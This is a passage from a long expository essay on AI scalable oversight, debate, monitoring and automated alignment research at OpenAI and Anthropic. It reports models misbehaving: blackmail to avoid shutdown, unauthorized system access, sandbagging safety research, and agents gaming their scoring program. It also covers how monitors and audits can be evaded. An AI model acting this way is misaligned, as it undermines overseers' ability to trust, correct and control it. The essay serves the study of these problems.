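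A critique is like a debate that stops after the first objection. ChatGPT does not defend its code, and no second critic challenges an invented bug, so the human reviewer has to sort the true objections from the false ones. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that a single critique might be much weaker than a debate. They also had not studied complex bugs spread over many lines, which may be hard to locate or explain and are the bugs most like an obfuscated argument.

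### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write answers that are easier to check, rather than using a critic to help the person checking them. To show why this might be necessary, they first trained a model on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors in judging these solutions as in judging less optimized ones.

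The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its pretraining compute. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trains in two roles. The "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that it scores highly. The sneaky solutions become training data for the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next.

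Ideally the game would end with both completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier always accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that having both properties is equivalent to reaching a certain equilibrium, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover responds as well as it can. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real networks are more limited, and their training may not reach the equilibrium, so the experiment aimed only for an approximation.

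By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could at the start, and more of its answers were correct. However, the prover gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a legibility tax, a form of the alignment tax that Leike thought tolerable in research. They suggested that the tax might shrink if one model solved the problem freely and a second rewrote the solution for readers. Training went badly both when the verifier was as large as the prover and when it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute.

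The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round reaches 5 × 9 but gives the result as 36. In one from the third round, all the arithmetic is right, and the only error is multiplying Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75.

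People's accuracy in judging sneaky solutions fell from round to round in a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues said had design flaws. When GPT-4 scored the solutions piece by piece, the lowest score within each solution was still very low on average. The errors in these solutions could fool a hurried person or a small model, but a stronger model could usually locate them, so the experiment did not test obfuscated arguments. The same training might produce such arguments on longer problems, because the sneaky prover is rewarded for a convincing wrong answer even if it cannot locate the error itself.

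Kirchner and colleagues compared their game to a one-turn debate in which the two provers argue for different answers. But the verifier never sees both solutions together, so they considered the game closer to consultancy, where a single model argues unopposed for an answer that may be right or wrong. In a debate, the helpful prover could have pointed to the number five in the sneaky solution, which the verifier had to notice alone in this game. The method also needs training problems with known answers that a model can justify in words.

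### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. The company disbanded the Superalignment team within days and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, despite the 20% OpenAI had promised it. He soon joined Anthropic. The papers on critics and prover-verifier games came out over the following two months and still credited the Superalignment team.

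### From one plan to many layers

*How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI's next general account of its approach, set out principles without a deadline or a central project. The company now expected a series of increasingly useful systems instead of the sudden leap to artificial general intelligence it had once imagined. It planned to learn how to make each system safe partly by releasing the one before it.

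In the statement, OpenAI adopted defense in depth, the use of several safeguards so that an accident would happen only if all of them failed. The company trains models to follow safety rules and resist manipulation, tests them before release, monitors them afterwards and protects its systems against intruders.

The protection this gives depends on whether the layers fail in the same cases. Three safeguards that each missed one harmful act in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their misses were unrelated, but one in ten if they all missed the same acts. OpenAI acknowledged that each safeguard has gaps but gave no evidence about how much the gaps overlap.

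OpenAI kept some of the Superalignment team's ideas. It said it wanted safety methods that improve as models become more capable, and its first example was AI-written critiques, which had helped people notice flaws during RLHF. It also mentioned formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program behaves as specified. In a short passage on scalable oversight, it discussed tools for inspecting and auditing what AI systems do, and systems that ask people for help when they are unsure. OpenAI still believed that more intelligent models could help align superintelligence, but said that this was "not yet proven".

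The statement does not mention debate. It discusses models that exploit human error, but not arguments whose flaws nobody can find. The same is true of *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most detailed of OpenAI's later statements. Neither says that OpenAI tried debate and gave it up, so the omission is not evidence that the company rejected it.

### Monitoring in 2026

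OpenAI wrote its August 2026 statement after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's risk policy. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. In the statement, OpenAI relies on three safeguards: monitoring, alignment training, and security measures that limit what a model can access.

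Monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more capable and expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards.

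If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. It required monitoring for every use of Astra with tools, and for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability level use tools.

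Like debate, this system is meant to use AI to direct scarce human attention where it is needed. But it mainly looks for forbidden actions, whereas debate is meant to test whether an answer is right. A model could write a subtly mistaken alignment proposal without stealing data or breaking into anything, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the investigators would notice.

Reading a model's reasoning might still help with some obfuscated arguments, because a model that sets out to defend a false conclusion may reveal its intention even if it does not know which of its steps is wrong. Reading the reasoning would not help if the model sincerely believed a flawed argument, and it depends on the written reasoning being honest. Kirchner and colleagues had warned that training a model's reasoning to suit its readers could make the model more likely to hide its intentions. OpenAI did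 not discuss that danger in its August statement.

OpenAI's alignment training came closer to the concerns of 2022. The company said it was improving its reward models to better detect unsafe behavior, training models to be honest about their actions and limitations, and discouraging them from exploiting weaknesses in rewards, graders or oversight. It did not explain how people would judge work they could not check themselves.

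In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

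OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, arranged the safeguards by stage. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and closely monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment when it releases them publicly. Isolation and monitoring limit the damage a badly trained model can do but, unlike debate, they do not provide a training signal.

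### Research by AI

Leike's plan depended on handing alignment research to AI, a goal the 2025 statement does not set. *Hello World*, the opening post of OpenAI's alignment research blog, says the company studies how to develop AI safely, "in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that can help build more capable versions of itself. It adds that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that this requires more technical work. It does not say how much of that work AI should do or how people would check it.

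Meanwhile, coding agents were reshaping AI research inside OpenAI by 2026, according to the company's *Research and releases* page. In September 2026 OpenAI repeated a call for "extreme caution" from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had cited the possibility of recursive self-improvement. In November the company reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, which is a serious problem for any plan to delegate alignment research to AI.

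At the end of that month, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to the news site ai-today.org in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), their proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. The first check would be how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold would be or what evidence would be enough to pass.

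## Anthropic's recommended research directions of 2025

Debate has a small place in Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems that its Alignment Science team published in January 2025. The list is for researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI but don't know what they could study today that developers would find useful later.

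### What a "tasting menu" can show

Team members described problems or directions they thought important, and the team sorted them into categories. Anthropic called the result a "tasting menu" and warned that it was neither a complete list nor a list of what the company was working on, coordinating or supporting. The team did some research in these areas, but it lacked the capacity for many of them and hoped others would take them up.

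A method's presence on the list is weak evidence that Anthropic relies on it. Debate might be there because Anthropic was using it, because Anthropic had stopped and wanted someone else to continue, or because one team member liked it. The list also doesn't cover how the methods would fit together or how anyone would find out that one had failed. The list is better evidence of which problems the team considered unsolved in early 2025 and how it thought about them.

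Anthropic had written more directly about its own research two years earlier. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists "versions of AI-AI debate" among the scalable oversight methods that the company was researching. Others were model-written evaluations and extensions of Constitutional AI, in which a model trains on AI feedback guided by written principles. Anthropic also gave debate as a reason to build large models, since it believed that smaller ones could not do it. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman described debate moderated by a human as the main agenda in his line of work. He hoped that people would rely on an answer only after fully understanding why it was correct, without deferring much to the model.

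Anthropic called its overall strategy a portfolio. It did not know whether alignment would be easy, hard or practically impossible, so it spread its effort over methods that would matter in different cases. It thought scaling supervision might be the most promising way to train safe systems with abilities beyond human level. For systems up to human level and somewhat past it, it thought the most promising way might be to reward a model for steps people understand instead of for results. It called interpretability "a big, risky bet".

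The bet on interpretability was meant to cover a weakness in the others. If oversight worked well, Anthropic expected to end up with models that passed even very hard alignment tests, either because they were aligned or because they were pretending to be. It thought telling these cases apart was "merely very difficult" with interpretability and nearly impossible without it. So even when debate was an active project at the company, Anthropic did not expect success at oversight to settle whether a model was safe. It also said it had little attachment to any particular research plan.

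### Debate among the other directions

In the 2025 list, Anthropic mentions debate twice, both times under scalable oversight. One mention is in a short passage on "recursive oversight", which uses AI assistance to improve poor oversight. Its first example is task decomposition, the idea behind iterated amplification. Its second is setting AI systems against each other, in debates or in prover-verifier games like those at OpenAI. The hope is that such a game has only one equilibrium, in which the model performs as well as it can, but Anthropic gives no argument for this. It notes that substantial work of this kind already exists and that more would be welcome.

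The other mention is a parenthesis in a proposal for an experiment, where debate is one technique to try.

The list does not rank debate against the other directions, several of which might catch a wrong answer after a judge had accepted it. Research on model cognition would investigate whether a model gave an answer because it thought the answer was correct or because it thought the user believed it. Activation monitoring is a less ambitious version that uses a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect one specified thing in a model's internal activity, such as the model writing insecure code. A strong model might disguise a vulnerability too well for a weaker reviewer to find, but the model's internal activity could still reveal it. However, developers may have to train the probe on synthetic examples, and it may then fail on the model's real outputs.

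In behavioral monitoring, a second AI system reads the first one's inputs and outputs. Anthropic worried that the monitor's failures would mostly occur when the first system misbehaves, because that system had manipulated the monitor or was colluding with it. Paraphrasing the output before the monitor reads it might help. Anomaly detection looks for unusual computation and doesn't require anyone to describe the bad behavior in advance. An ambitious version might detect inputs where a strong model understands something that a weak one does not. This would help a judge know when to distrust their own verdict, but Anthropic knew of no work on it.

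Two more directions rely on models generalizing well despite poor oversight. One is weak-to-strong generalization, which OpenAI had tested in 2023. The other is easy-to-hard generalization, in which developers train a model only on easy tasks that people can label confidently and hope that what it learns carries over to hard ones. Anthropic thought this might be especially useful where people's labels on the hard tasks would be systematically wrong, since the model would never train on those labels.

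### A reward with predictable mistakes

The scalable oversight section is most detailed on how oversight goes wrong. Anthropic writes R for the reward used in training, such as the verdicts of fallible human raters, and R* for the true reward, which depends on whether answers are correct. Nobody has access to R* on hard tasks.

R can be noisy, because even experts disagree about hard problems, and it can be expensive to collect. Neither is as bad as a systematic error. Write the reward for an answer y as

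R(y) = R*(y) + e(y),

where e is the error, R − R*. If e is random and averages to zero for every answer, then the answer with the highest expected reward is also the one with the highest true reward, and enough data will reveal it. But if e is predictably large for certain wrong answers, one of those may earn the most. A model with a good understanding of human error can predict e and look for such answers.

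Anthropic compared this to a student who learns to get high grades from a less intelligent teacher with answers the student knows are flawed. It considered systematic errors like these, which the model can exploit, to be the most challenging case for scalable oversight.

Recursive oversight is meant to reduce the error in stages. Developers use the reward R to train assistants, use those assistants to help produce a better reward R′, and repeat the process to get R″ and so on. This works only if assistants trained on a flawed reward can expose its flaws, so Filan's worry about pseudo-critiques applies at every stage.

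### The proposed testbed

To study the problem, Anthropic suggested starting with a task where R* is available and deliberately adding systematic errors to R* to get R. Researchers would make sure that the model, M, understood the errors, for example by explaining some of them in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). They would then train M on R, possibly after applying an oversight technique, such as adding debate or using only the episodes where they were very confident that R was correct. Finally, they would score M by R*.

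As an invented example, suppose the task is 1,000 math questions and R* gives one point for each correct answer. The researchers create R by also giving a point to any wrong answer that cites a named theorem, and they tell M about this quirk. Before training, M does its best and gets 700 questions right. Of its 300 wrong answers, 30 happen to cite a theorem, so it scores 730 under R and 700 under R*.

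Training on R teaches M to cite a theorem every time, which raises its score under R to 1,000. Wrong answers now score as well as right ones, so training no longer rewards M for working the problems out. Suppose that only 500 of its answers are still correct. Anyone who could see only R would think M had become perfect.

Now the researchers add debate. A second copy of M attacks each answer, and the judge takes the point away if this critic shows that the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose the critic succeeds against 80% of wrong answers and never against a right one. A wrong answer then earns 0.2 points on average, so M does best by going back to solving the problems. Its true score returns to 700, and its score by the new reward, R′, is 760. The gap between the two scores has shrunk from 500 points to 60.

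The result is much worse if M learns to support its wrong answers with obfuscated 100-step arguments, in which the critic has only a 1 in 100 chance of picking the false step.

| Answer | R* | R | R′ (with debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, cites a theorem that doesn't apply | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, cites a theorem in a 100-step argument with a flaw nobody can locate | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |

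M can now score 997 under R′ by answering 700 questions correctly and obfuscating on the other 300. R′ gives little incentive to solve even the 700, because a correct answer scores only 0.01 more than an obfuscated one. Another round of debate doesn't help. The next critic can't find the false step either, so R″ has the same error as R′.

Anthropic's list does not mention obfuscated arguments, but they fit its hardest case. The judge makes a predictable error by approving long arguments in which nobody finds a mistake, and M only has to learn that the judge does this.

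The testbed would expose this failure because the researchers could compare 997 with 700, but in real use nobody would have the 700. The testbed covers only errors that researchers have thought of, since they have to plant each one and make sure that M understands it.

Anthropic's other suggested technique was to train only where R is very likely to be correct, which resembles Leike's rule of discarding work that nobody can verify. This would avoid rewarding M for obfuscated arguments, provided that the researchers left out all long and fragile arguments. M would then get no training on questions that need such arguments, so its behavior on them would depend on generalization.

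### Looking for honesty inside the model

Anthropic also described "another source of hope": honest responses might share some structure that researchers can identify. This would not require better verdicts, because researchers could use the model's own knowledge of whether it is being honest to pick out the answers it believes, without comparing its answers to their own best guess.

Honesty is a different goal from accuracy, because a model can say what it believes even when its beliefs are false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured the two separately and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

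*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to search for a model's beliefs. Researchers ask a model whether a claim is true, add "yes" to one copy of the prompt and "no" to another, and record the model's internal activity for each. They then look for a pattern in the activity that gives the two copies opposite and confident scores, as a representation of truth should. They don't need to label any claims as true or false to do this.

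But other things can produce the same pattern. Samuel Marks leads a team at Anthropic that works on detecting lies, among other problems, according to his profile at MATS, a research training program. In *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, he considered two classifiers that give the same answers on every case people can check. One reports what is true, which corresponds to R*, and the other reports what smart humans would think is true, which corresponds to R. Debate tries to separate such models by having them justify their answers, while Marks wanted to examine how the models reached those answers.

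Marks and his coauthors had already had a small success with a classifier. They trained it on texts in which a person's gender and profession always went together, so it had no way to learn from the training data which of the two it was supposed to predict. It mostly learned gender, and was only 62% accurate on profession when tested on texts in which the two did not always go together. Without using any texts of that second kind, the researchers found the 67 internal features that contributed most to the classifier's answers, judged that 55 were related to gender, and switched those off. Accuracy on profession rose to 89%, and to 93% after they retrained the final layer on the original data.

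People can easily tell a feature for gender from one for profession. Marks expected the approach to fail on a harder pair, "true" and "true according to smart humans", because he saw no way to tell those features apart. A detector that picked up "true according to smart humans" would classify as true the same answers that fool a judge.

### Would it help if the debater can't find the flaw?

Suppose researchers did have a reliable detector. Its value against an obfuscated argument would depend on what the debaters believe.

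In Barnes and Christiano's basic case, both debaters know that the conclusion is false. If Alice knows that exactly one of her 100 sub-claims is false but has no idea which, she can be 99% confident in each of them. A detector that examined her argument step by step would find almost nothing wrong, because she nearly believes each step. But she doesn't believe the conclusion, so the judge should ask her about that. The judge could also test Bob when he says that there must be a mistake somewhere. He would pass if he were honest and fail if he were casting doubt on a sound argument. The judge could then tell a flawed argument from a sound one, which debate alone does not allow, and nobody would have to locate the flaw.

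Barnes and Christiano had already pointed in this direction. They saw two ways forward. One was to identify a restricted class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find, and the other was to find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without verifying it through debate each time.

But Alice may often not know whether her conclusion is true. Barnes and Christiano's recipe for building an obfuscated argument starts with an answer that "may or may not be true". A detector would then have to recognize that she is claiming more confidence than she has. Canavan and colleagues tested a similar case by mixing math solutions with political opinions, which have no factual answer. A good method should have given the opinions middling scores. Many methods were at least as confident about the opinions as about the math, and one classed all the politically liberal answers as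 correct.

If Alice sincerely believes a flawed argument, there is no lie to detect. Bob might still know better, but when the debaters are copies of one model, they will often share the mistake. In related work, OpenAI trains models to write a separate confession after answering. According to *How confessions can keep language models honest*, when confessions fail, it is usually because the model is confused or didn't realize it had made a mistake.

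How much this matters depends on the danger. Barnes and Christiano were mainly concerned with a model that recommends a harmful plan while knowing its effects, and an honesty detector is well suited to that. It is much less useful to a company that has handed its alignment research to AI and receives a proposal with a flaw that neither the model nor anyone else has noticed.

### How well lie detectors work

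Existing detectors are not reliable enough for either purpose. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four of them. When the researchers instructed or pressured models to lie, the detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on truths) was between 0.81 and 0.85, and detection worked better on more capable models. When training had built the lying into the model, the three detectors that did not read the model's written reasoning scored between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is guessing. The fourth read the reasoning and scored 0.82, but the test favored it because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. The result for trained-in lying is more relevant here, because a debater that had learned to deceive a judge would have done so in training.

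Detectors also tend to learn the particular lies in their training data. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether they had lied. They measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth. This rate rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Simply asking a much larger model scored higher, at 0.98 or more.

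In some of Hopkins and colleagues' tests, a star marked one of the answers to a multiple-choice question. The model chose the starred answer and gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. The researchers had labeled this as lying, but they suggest that the part of the process that writes the explanation may have no access to what caused the choice. The model would then be making up a reason without concealing anything. A debater that reached its answer in a similar way could pass an honesty test while giving the judge an argument unrelated to why it chose that answer.

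Any detector that developers use in training also becomes part of R, and the model can learn to exploit its mistakes. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that such training can produce honest models or models that deceive without setting off the detector, depending partly on how many lies the detector catches.

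## Anthropic's stated strategy since the recommendations

If no single test can establish that a model is honest, a developer can run several and hope that a dishonest model fails at least one. Sam Bowman proposed a strategy of this kind in *Putting up Bumpers*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in April 2025. He wrote that the idea had already motivated major parts of the company's safety research, so the essay is closer to company strategy than two later ones in which Anthropic alignment leads Evan Hubinger and Jan Leike gave their own views. None of the three essays discusses debate.

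### Many imperfect checks

Bowman had in mind early systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. Developers would train such a system with human preferences, AI feedback and "present-day forms of scalable oversight". At several points they would audit it with many methods in parallel, including interpretability and attempts to provoke bad behavior. If an audit found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and try again. Once a model passed, they would release and keep monitoring it.

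Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. It found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks in tests, and partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

Scalable oversight helps train the model in this plan, but it is not one of the bumpers. Bowman conceded that the approach largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. He relied instead on how hard it would be to evade half a dozen well-built checks at once. A misaligned model would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and any internal activity researchers can interpret, and also distinguish real opportunities for harm from staged ones.

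Like the tests OpenAI planned in 2023, this loop selects for models that pass, whether or not they are aligned. Suppose the checks catch 99% of misaligned models and pass every aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in 100 does, about half of the models that pass are misaligned. Bowman thought that developers with excellent versions of all his checks might repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three checks, even a handful of repeats could end badly.

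He expected the strategy to start failing once systems reasoned much better than people, which is the situation debate was designed for. He hoped that by then developers would have trustworthy AI researchers to help them find a better one.

### How an automated audit works

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that Anthropic was measuring its progress with automated auditing, which he called the best overall measure of a model's alignment, although a very imperfect one.

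An audit uses AI models in three roles. Researchers give an auditor model a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or an AI system that faces shutdown unless it harms people. The auditor acts out the scenario with the model under test, called the target, and tries to get it to misbehave. A judge model then reads the whole exchange and scores it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran such audits with Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. One audit tested whether a model would help with a disguised harmful request. The auditor had to invent a new disguise, such as a role-play or a claim of authority. The judge scored the model's worst behavior in the conversation, giving 1 for a clear refusal and 8 to 10 for concrete help that someone could act on.

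Like debate, an audit sets one AI system against another in front of a judge. But the auditor searches for a situation in which the target behaves badly, while a debater searches for a mistake in what its opponent says. The auditor gets no reward for refuting the target's arguments. Suppose the target has written a 100-step alignment proposal in which one step is false. An audit might reveal that the target would lie to avoid a shutdown, but the auditor has no reason to look for the false step. If the judge doesn't notice it either, the proposal does not affect the target's score.

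By this measure, Leike saw rapid progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. In some earlier tests, models had blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. The rate of this kind of misbehavior fell to essentially zero after Anthropic added a modest amount of training data on such situations.

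A model may behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognize tests. The final model recognized tests less often and behaved better, so Leike thought that test recognition explained little of the improvement.

The following summer, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning is a problem for any method that looks for bad intentions, because a model that has convinced itself of a convenient conclusion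 may not have any.

### What the risk reports rest on

Anthropic makes its formal case for the safety of its models in a series of risk reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. According to a summary of Bowman's talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), the report took six months and involved hundreds of people. Developers had expected to argue that a model was incapable of serious harm, aligned, or under control. The summary calls this approach inadequate for current models, which can already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring.

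In April 2026 Anthropic still rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised its estimate to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, builds its case on eight claims, none about debate. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably could not undermine oversight without leaving signs. Another is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior generally. The report gives four supports for this claim, including the company's alignment assessment and its experience with earlier models. If the first claim is wrong, the others are weaker too, because an absence of warning signs is reassuring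 only if a misaligned model would have produced some. Anthropic lists as limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than it believes.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already questioned the assessment in its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the assessment's sensitivity, or how likely it is to detect misalignment that is really there. METR also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called this second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment,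 which covers models in the Claude family.

The August report also covers diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly worse safety research across many tasks. Because no single piece of work need contain an obvious fault, this is the danger most like an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Anthropic judged that its safeguards would probably prevent diffuse sandbagging from causing a catastrophe. The research listed on its *Alignment Science Blog* is more reassuring about open sabotage than about this kind. In March 2025 the company's researchers found that models could already sabotage machine learning experiments and research decisions without simple AI monitors catching them. A January 2026 post reported that audits could catch models trained to sabotage Anthropic overtly.

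### Tasks without a clear score

Audits work partly because people can still read and understand what models do. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger called most current models pretty well aligned. But he argued that they had not yet required solving the hard part of the problem, which includes overseeing systems whose mistakes are too subtle for people to catch.

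Scalable oversight would then have to work without known answers. Hubinger thought there were many possible ideas and that models were becoming capable enough to try them, but he didn't single out any method. He was more specific about interpretability, saying that a more capable model may get better at acting aligned during a test, but that he saw no clear reason why it should get better at avoiding the thought that it is acting.

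Leike also described current alignment work as "easy mode". He acknowledged that Anthropic had focused its scalable oversight research for much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear measure of success, and had not made much progress. He didn't really know why, but his best guess was that reasoning doesn't improve models' performance on the fuzzy tasks for which researchers have labels.

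Leike did not say whether the team had tried debate. If his guess is right, the disappointing results are only weak evidence against debate, because exchanging arguments can hardly help with questions on which reasoning doesn't help. But researchers would then also lack a good way to test debate, because they need labels to measure success, and the tasks that have labels may be ones on which reasoning doesn't help.

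Leike did not think this blocked the plan he had brought from OpenAI. He still wanted to build a model as good as people at alignment research, which would then work on aligning superintelligence, but he added that people should be able to trust the model more than themselves. Researchers would be able to follow its work because alignment research is their own field.

He also argued that much alignment research isn't fuzzy. Researchers can score work on scalable oversight by the performance gap recovered (PGR), work on released models by automated audits, and work on containing untrusted models by automated attacks. In other areas they might write a scoring guide and refine it until it is hard to cheat. By the end of 2025 Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up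 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

Hubinger called handing research to AI a very good plan, but he wanted people to keep working on the hard problems. He argued that automation will probably be gradual, so people may still have much of the work to do when those problems arrive. Aligning the automated researcher may also require solving some of them first. People who have not studied these problems will be poor judges of an AI's work on them, and a race between developers may leave little time at the end. He and Leike disagree mostly about timing. Leike expected a trustworthy automated researcher to come before the hard problems, and Hubinger was less sure.

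### Teams of Claude researchers

Anthropic's researchers tested the plan on problems with a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents OpenAI's 2023 problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings, and a remote program returned each attempt's performance gap recovered (PGR).

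Two of the human researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of predicting which chat responses people prefer. One of these methods trained the strong model to write critiques for the weak one, so it is related to debate. The researchers' best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

The agents' best method also worked on math and coding tasks, but another promising one failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance.

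The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit the whole set and see whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers blocked some tricks, but the agents found others.

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training time on one processor, and the evaluators disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

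For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because they could learn from each result and their best score came from roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results.

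The last experiment was closest to the plan of having one generation of AI align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a set of automated audits. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Debate played almost no part in this work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues mention it once, as a way to make a model's list of research ideas more varied. Chen and colleagues used one AI monitor to check each method's code for forbidden shortcuts, and another to check that the code matched the agent's written description. An agent had to get past both monitors, but no opponent was rewarded for finding a flaw in its reasoning.

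The experiments show that AI agents can do useful alignment research when a program can score the results. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging" and presents its benchmarks and audits as measures of common failures.

### Mistakes that copies share

A reader of Leike's essay objected that automated researchers could all make the same subtle mistakes. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different errors and criticize each other. If one model, or a few closely related models, does most of the research, the other copies are likely to miss a mistake that one copy makes.

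The reader added that even ordinary research code requires judgment, so judgment isn't confined to a few fuzzy tasks that people could check separately. A model writing such code decides what to plot, how to organize the program and which patterns to report, and any of these decisions could introduce a subtle error. The reader also expected such errors to become more common as models moved beyond human work, because the models would have fewer human examples to learn from.

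Leike's essay suggests compensating for poor judgment by letting models try many things, keeping the most interesting results and having models replicate those many times. Replication is a good defense against lucky results, but if every copy misunderstands what an experiment measures, the replications will repeat the mistake.

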